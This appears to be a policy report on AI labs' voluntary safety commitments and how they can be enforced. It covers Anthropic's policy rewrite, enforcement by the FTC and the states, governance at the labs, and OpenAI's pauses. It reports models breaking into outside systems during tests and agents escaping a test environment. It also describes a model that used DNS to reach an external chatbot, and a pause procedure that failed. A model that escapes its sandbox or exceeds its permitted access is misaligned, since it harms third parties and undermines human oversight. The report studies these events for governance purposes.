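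| First threshold for automated research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it already had. It promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, and to try to match any competitor that has better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. An outsider still checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

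The change to the research threshold may have mattered more in practice than the pause. In the same month, Anthropic was making the contested argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level researcher's job. Under the old policy, if a model could do that job, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and the obligation. At the higher threshold that remained, Anthropic committed only to pursue the relevant goals on its own list, and it described those goals as non-binding.

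Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't confidently say they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it would easily pass, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

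These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have led to very costly safeguards or a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything, and that Anthropic will make some effort but won't let safety interfere much with its business. One of FLI's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

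Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They still criticise Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024, 16 months before the rewrite that made headlines, the second version made the promise much weaker by widening this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

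Competition is a good reason not to make an unconditional promise to pause. It is a weaker excuse for withdrawing one, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause. Williams and Freund add that, if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. On the other hand, the new risk reports have led to real scrutiny, such as METR's review in November, and under the old policy there might have been no report to review.

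Anthropic has also revised the policy much more often since rewriting it. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists as many versions in the four and a half months after the rewrite as in the 29 months before.

Other labs have moved in the same direction. According to FLI, OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, which means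 neither lab would have to stop alone.

### What the scores miss

Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published, which may differ from what they had done. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, even if it had the good reason that a description would help a thief. FLI could make the opposite mistake and rate a company too highly, because it cannot verify the companies' statements and has to assume that they are true.

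The summer's incidents show how much a scorecard can miss. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, models from Anthropic and Google had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but neither company had noticed, and only a search of the test records could have uncovered the break-ins. The index published in July ranked Anthropic first, but FLI could not have taken the break-ins into account, and Anthropic could not have reported them in its survey answers.

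Companies can also score well because a promise is vague. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. They gave credit for any constructive step, since the White House had never said what "protecting children" required. A company could have failed a more specific promise, such as one to detect a certain share of abusive images.

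A lab that makes more promises has more chances to break one. Suppose one lab makes 20 specific promises and keeps 16, while another makes two vague ones and keeps both. The first lab's compliance rate is 80% and the second's is 100%, but the first has probably done far more for safety. DeepSeek and Alibaba can't have broken the Seoul commitments, because they never signed them. If critics look only at broken promises, they give labs a reason to promise less.

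Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking every company the same questions. But they count every question equally, so outside testing is worth one point in 30, the same as supporting education about AI. Readers who mainly want to know whether outsiders can examine a lab's models will learn more from the answers to a few questions than from the total score.

### Did the promises change anything?

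Some of the labs' actions would be hard to explain without the promises. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, within about a week of the Seoul deadline. Anthropic says it built better filters for questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons because of its own policy. It turned them on in May 2025 to meet the safeguard requirements it had set for more capable models. This is the company's own account, but other labs have since introduced similar filters.

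The promises were also followed by kinds of outside access that had little precedent. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, and Wang and colleagues counted these towards the 2023 promise to share information with governments. They found no equivalent at the other 14 companies. METR's place inside Anthropic followed a public promise by the company's chief executive. OpenAI's pause on Astra in August is the clearest case of a lab interrupting its work because of its own threshold, although it came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had other reasons to be careful.

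It is harder to tell how much the promises changed companies' behavior in general. In FLI's index, five of the seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments have a framework, and neither of the two that didn't sign has one. But companies that already intended to write a framework had less reason to refuse to sign. The White House scores have the same problem. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start.

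To tell whether a promise changed what a company did, researchers need to know what it was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done about each part and what they changed. The Accord could be a better test than the earlier promises, because FLI recorded the practices of five of its six signatories less than four months before they signed. If all five have outside auditors in January, the Accord will be a likely cause. But the companies have not promised to name their auditors, so researchers may not be able to tell whether they have them.

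## What can make a voluntary promise enforceable?

If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January 2027, nobody can fine it under the Accord, which contains no penalties. It may still face legal action under other laws. Consumer law treats a public promise rather like an advertisement, some states require a lab to follow its own safety framework, and investors and customers can sue over what a company told them. Most of these routes are new or untested against frontier labs.

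### Testing two promises for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a representation, omission or practice is legally deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

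Suppose a company misses the 31 December deadline to "hire an external auditor". The FTC would first have to show that the company made a representation. Stan reported that the dated promise appeared in a White House statement on X, so the company might say that these were the government's words. This defence is weak if the company had agreed to the text. The FTC has also told AI companies to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. But the companies made this promise to the president's task force, not to customers.

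Next, the promise must be likely to mislead. It names an act and a date, so it is easy to check against the facts. However, a promise about the future isn't a lie just because the company fails to keep it. A company that was negotiating with an auditor in December and signed in mid-January could say it had described its plans honestly. The FTC would have a better case if the company gave up looking and let its customers keep believing an auditor was at work. The hardest case is a company that hires a firm to check one control for a week. It has hired an external auditor, so the FTC would have to argue that a reasonable consumer understood the phrase to mean more.

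Finally, the promise has to be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC usually presumes that an express claim is material, even though few people choose a chatbot based on who audits its maker. The signatories also expected the Accord's controls and audits to give the public confidence in AI. Testimony from a hospital that had picked a model partly because of the promised audit would be good evidence of materiality.

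The promise to "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by 31 January is much harder to enforce. It describes an intention, so the FTC would have to show that the company never meant to meet that date or made no real effort to do so. The proof would be in the company's own files, perhaps an email advising the directors not to set a date. Even with proof of a lie, the FTC would need to explain why the timing of the meeting mattered to consumers.

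The penalty for a first offence is also mild. The FTC typically gets an order telling the company to change its conduct, and it generally can't collect civil penalties until the company breaks that order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC would probably order a lab without an auditor to hire one, and seek fines if it still didn't.

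### The Cato Institute's argument

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the Accord is enforceable because the companies made their promises in public. The FTC can punish any company that breaks them, while labs stay free to choose their auditors and the government doesn't have to license anyone. Cato also thinks that if a model causes damage, the record of an audit could help a judge tell recklessness from a true accident.

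Cato itself raises several difficulties. The Accord doesn't say who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. A new lab that never signed has made no promise that could be enforced. A court might one day treat the Accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but someone would have to bring that case and win. Cato also worries that a government with no clear limits on its role could use the Accord to punish companies it dislikes, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

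Lawyers made the same argument about the 2023 White House commitments. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce them, and pointed to the hundreds of cases the agency had brought over privacy policies. It acknowledged that most of those cases settled, so courts have seldom tested the theory's limits. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the 2023 commitments.

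In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement applying deception law to companies that secretly steer their AI systems away from accurate answers. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the agency believes that AI companies have promised consumers, explicitly and implicitly, the most accurate output they can produce. In *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) objected for the think tank TechFreedom that express claims about accuracy and fairness cannot support a deception case. If the FTC is right and such general claims are enough, a lab could hardly argue that a promise to hire an auditor by a set date is too vague.

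It is less clear whether the FTC would want to bring the case. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in January 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December dates with the companies. An official who helped arrange a promise might be more eager to enforce it, or more reluctant to admit that it failed.

### California's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general can act under their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face break-in, in the first big test of this approach. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims.

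The first claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped the test environment. The state also says OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. A court may therefore have to decide what a lab's general safety assurances commit it to, which is harder than deciding whether it hired an auditor by a certain date.

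The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct harming a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This claim doesn't depend on a promise, so it would work equally well against a lab that had never said anything about safety.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

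California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of about 80 loss-of-control incidents once against the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted 100,000 misled users instead, each defendant would owe $250 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order changing how the company operates. The order would probably matter most, because it could require safeguards that OpenAI had only promised.

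The investigation that led to the suit also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's account that the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An attorney general checking on an Accord auditor would face a smaller version of the same problem, since the contract would be in the lab's files.

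Other states have sued under similar laws, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If Florida won, the court would make outside review compulsory for OpenAI. Eight more states sued in October. They also want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

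### Three state laws on safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework. All three laws are aimed at the few companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
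| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | One, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

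The framework laws remove most of the difficulties of a deception case. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists a developer's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" as a violation in itself. If a lab wrote into its framework that it would hire an auditor by 31 December and then didn't, the attorney general would only have to show that the framework contained the promise and that the lab broke it. It wouldn't matter whether any consumer had read the promise. But if the promise appears only in the Accord, missing the deadline doesn't violate this part of SB 53.

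SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that told the public an audit of its framework was under way when it had no auditor could break this rule even if nobody bought anything as a result.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The penalty clause also seems untested against a frontier lab. The heading of California's suit against OpenAI lists the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

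One reason may be that SB 53 did not cover the summer's worst incident. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, or in some cases if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

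Illinois goes furthest on outside review. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer follows its framework. The developer publishes a redacted summary, but the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general, who can sue, will therefore receive the evidence every year without a subpoena. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance starts in January 2027.

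TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois AI accountability bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This is a fair criticism when a lab's framework is vague, since an auditor has little basis for judging whether the lab kept a promise to reduce risks "sufficiently". The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, doesn't let private citizens sue.

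California has so far encouraged audits without requiring them. Under a September 2026 law, an audit can help a company reduce its liability for harm caused by AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order in late 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or a court to override it. Congress has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By October 2026, California Attorney General Bonta had opposed all three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

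The FTC's proposed policy statement is part of the same effort. The law firm Steptoe explains its theory in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. A company that changes its AI's answers to comply with a state law might be deceiving consumers, and federal law could then override the state's. The theory doesn't fit the three framework laws well, because they require a company to publish a safety policy, follow it and report incidents, and a company can do all of that without making any answer less accurate. A federal statute that replaced these laws would be a much greater threat to them.

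### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has a binding law and a voluntary document that fills in the details. The law, the AI Act, has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

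The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply and must convince the European Commission by other means. A company therefore avoids much less by not signing the Code than by not signing the Accord.

The Code's safety chapter requires companies to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. It allows two exceptions:

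- The company can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Companies could stretch both. The first depends on the developer's own comparison, and the second could become common while good evaluators are scarce. But a company has to explain its evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge a weak excuse. No official has that role under the Seoul commitments.

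Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the clause on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the highest penalty for one violation of SB 53. These powers are four months old, so a first fine is probably some way off. They apply only when a company places a model on the European market, so they may not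 cover a prototype that a lab uses only internally.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies on the same law as California's first claim. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), the plaintiffs want an order banning each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They don't ask the court to hold the labs to their promises.

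The plaintiffs argue that the companies violate California's public policy on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. As evidence of danger, they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a California law under which a developer can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

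Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs has some chance. The remedy is a bigger difficulty, because even a judge who believed every allegation might hesitate to freeze an industry that the legislature has chosen to regulate by requiring frameworks and reports. A narrower order, such as one requiring each lab to carry out the outside testing it has promised, would be easier to grant but wouldn't give the plaintiffs what they want.

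### Investors and customers

A company that sells shares to the public takes on stricter duties about what it says. When it first lists on the stock market, investors can sue over a materially false statement in its registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. If Anthropic stated in that document that an independent auditor reviewed its safety controls, but it had not hired one, shareholders who lost money could have a claim. Companies already on the market, such as Google and Meta, have more protection, because investors who sue them for fraud usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

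US law shields many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with proper warnings, but the shield doesn't cover initial public offerings. A statement of intent such as "We aim to convene a board committee in January" is therefore slightly riskier for a lab about to list than for one that has been public for years.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, not people whom a model might harm. It also rewards thorough warnings. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were not told of the risk, but it does not change the company's safeguards.

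Customers can enforce a promise more directly by putting it in a contract. A hospital group could require its AI supplier to have an independent audit each year and hand over the report, with the right to end the contract if the supplier doesn't. The hospital group would then only have to prove that it never received the report. Most customers accept a lab's standard terms, so this route suits governments and very large companies. The Illinois law may help smaller buyers because it will give them an audit summary to ask for.

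### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

OpenAI has also made promises to officials who could have stopped its restructuring. A nonprofit controlled the company, and in 2025 it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. After a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritised safety and stayed in California. Under the terms, directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' returns when dealing with safety, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release.

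These undertakings are firmer than the Accord because OpenAI got something in return, and the officials it dealt with supervise charities and can go to court. A breach might lead to a court order or a new dispute about the restructuring. But a breach would be hard to prove, because an attorney general would have to show that directors put profit first in a particular decision, and minutes rarely record that. California's November suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but its heading doesn't rely on the undertakings. The other labs that signed the Accord have no controlling charity, so this method wouldn't work on them.

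### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

Lawyers for a lab have reason to prefer "aim to" to "will", because under SB 53 the lab can be fined for breaking any specific promise in its framework, while a vague promise is almost impossible to break. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* describes the statute as requiring developers to commit to their own plan for balancing risks and benefits, which leaves them room to choose a modest one. Privacy law is a discouraging precedent, since the FTC has enforced companies' own privacy policies for decades, and Kelley Drye called those policies "famous for being opaque and/or overly complex".

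The evidence from AI is suggestive at best. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons and had begun loosening the promise well before the law existed. A fine of $1 million is also too small to explain much, because a lab that thinks a pause would cost it billions has a far stronger reason to drop the promise than anything in SB 53.

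I worry more about labs becoming less candid than about them making fewer promises. California uses OpenAI's long record of warning about AI cyberattacks to argue that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable, and the nonprofits use the executives' warnings similarly. OpenAI also disclosed its role in the break-in, though SB 53 didn't require it to. Lawyers at other labs will have noticed that a lab that kept quiet would have given its opponents less evidence to use against it.

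Lawmakers can limit both problems by requiring what they most want companies to promise or disclose. A company can't avoid a mandatory incident report by staying silent, or weaken a mandatory annual audit by wording its promise more loosely. Illinois requires an audit but doesn't set the standard for it, so the auditor will still measure each lab against a framework that the lab wrote.

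## Who inside a lab decides on safeguards?

The state framework laws mostly hold a lab to rules it wrote for itself, so a lot depends on who inside the company writes those rules and who can block a release. At the five best-known American labs, safety staff make recommendations and executives decide. The labs differ mainly in whether anyone can overrule or dismiss those executives.

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Who chooses those people |
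|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he designates | The nonprofit foundation's board and its safety committee | The foundation's directors choose their own successors |
| Anthropic | Safety and evaluation teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors | A trust elects a growing share of directors, shareholders the rest |
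| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers | Internal safety councils and executives | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Shareholders; two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Research and risk teams | Senior executives | Mark Zuckerberg, and formally the board | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Staff responsible for particular risks | xAI's management, under Elon Musk | SpaceX's board | Shareholders; Musk has a majority of the votes |

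### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads two reports on a model, one about what it can do and one about how well its safeguards work. The group then estimates the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The company's leadership, which Altman heads, also appoints the group's members, who might advise him against a release.

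The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI because it appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was originally a member. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024 and gave it authority to delay launches. OpenAI later reinforced this power in commitments to two attorneys general.

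No other lab in the table has a standing body with an explicit power to stop a release on safety grounds. But the foundation is not fully separate from the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman.

The committee has less control over the rules themselves. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, executives and several senior safety, security and legal staff can propose changes. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required. Material changes then go to the committee "for oversight", a weaker requirement than approval. The company publishes these changes within 30 days of making them. For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks.

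### Anthropic's trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. The October 2024 version of the company's scaling policy set this out. Under that version, changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic created the trust to address the worry that shareholders will elect directors who care mostly about profit. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In 2023, Anthropic gave them a special class of shares with the right to elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority.

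The trustees therefore can't block a model themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and the board would then have to overrule Amodei. That would take too long to stop a launch scheduled for next week, but the trustees' influence over the board could matter a great deal over several years. Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

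### Founders and parent companies

Google DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and gave up in 2021. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, corporate bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, whose members work for the company, decide how to respond to a dangerous result. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent, Alphabet. Pichai answers to a board, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes that elect it.

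At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also controls who sits on the board. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and he holds most of its shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's directors can advise him to delay a model, but if he disagrees, he can replace them at the next shareholder meeting. Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, but it dropped that status in 2024.

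Founder control has one advantage for safety. Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel a profitable model without fearing for his job, though nobody else at either company can make him do it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal power over its chief executive than almost any other board in the industry when it tried to use that power. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this without consulting investors or staff.

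Over the following weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had committed billions of dollars to the company, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

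The board's vote was valid, but it had little practical effect without the staff and the computers. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with hardly any researchers to pursue its safety mission. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions in particular. The directors gave the public little explanation, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. A law firm's later review concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors had been unable to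 do their job long before the dispute over his dismissal.

A month later OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework. As quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it had the advisory group send its reports to the leadership and the board at the same time, with the leadership making decisions that the board could reverse. Sending the reports directly to the board was a sensible response to the information problem. The board can also delay one model more easily than it can fire the chief executive, because a delay doesn't force employees to choose a side. But if a chief executive defied the safety committee, the foundation's last resort would still be to remove the chief executive, which failed in 2023.

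### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

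Anthropic chose the recipients, and it wrote in the model's system card that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. The company deserves some credit for going further than its written rules required and giving up revenue to do so. But the most consequential access decision of the year followed no rule that Anthropic had published in advance, so the company could have made the opposite choice without breaking any commitment in the policy.

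"Critical software" is a reasonable standard, but it leaves a lot to judgement. A large bank made the list of launch partners, while a hospital with its own old software had to hope that its suppliers had access. Maintainers of open-source software could at least apply. Amazon and Google, also on the list, were major investors in Anthropic. They would probably have qualified under any sensible rule, because so much of the internet runs on their servers, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic weighed the less obvious cases.

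The government also had some influence. White House officials reportedly objected when Anthropic proposed extending access to about 70 more organisations, though no law required the company to ask the officials.

In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which drew on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people. Neither company had adopted either option as a general policy. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house does not eliminate its risks, and OpenAI's experience in September supports this.

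### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused work after the Hugging Face break-in in July. It stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed jobs to restart one by one. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

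During this period, OpenAI was also deciding what to do about Astra. On 7 August it determined that the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Astra had launched by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned it among the company's recent releases. OpenAI had judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model within five weeks of its first finding.

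The August announcement also set out when staff should stop a run. If the monitoring system raised its highest-priority alert and the safety, security and research teams could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were "expected to pause the activity". OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The procedure failed on 20 September. A model in training had to identify a person from public information, and its search tools weren't finding the answer. It discovered that it could reach the outside world through DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to put questions to an external chatbot. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) gives the timeline:

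- 9:50: the first answer arrives from outside.
- 10:02: the monitor raises a highest-priority alert.
- 10:05: a person acknowledges the alert.
- 12:34: someone stops the run by hand.

Under the August rule, the teams should have stopped the run by 10:32 unless they had shown that the alert was false. It continued for another two hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the run had failed to shut down automatically and that there was confusion about whether anyone should stop it manually. The monitor worked well and an employee responded in three minutes, but OpenAI had given three teams the job of pausing a run without making sure that a particular person would do it.

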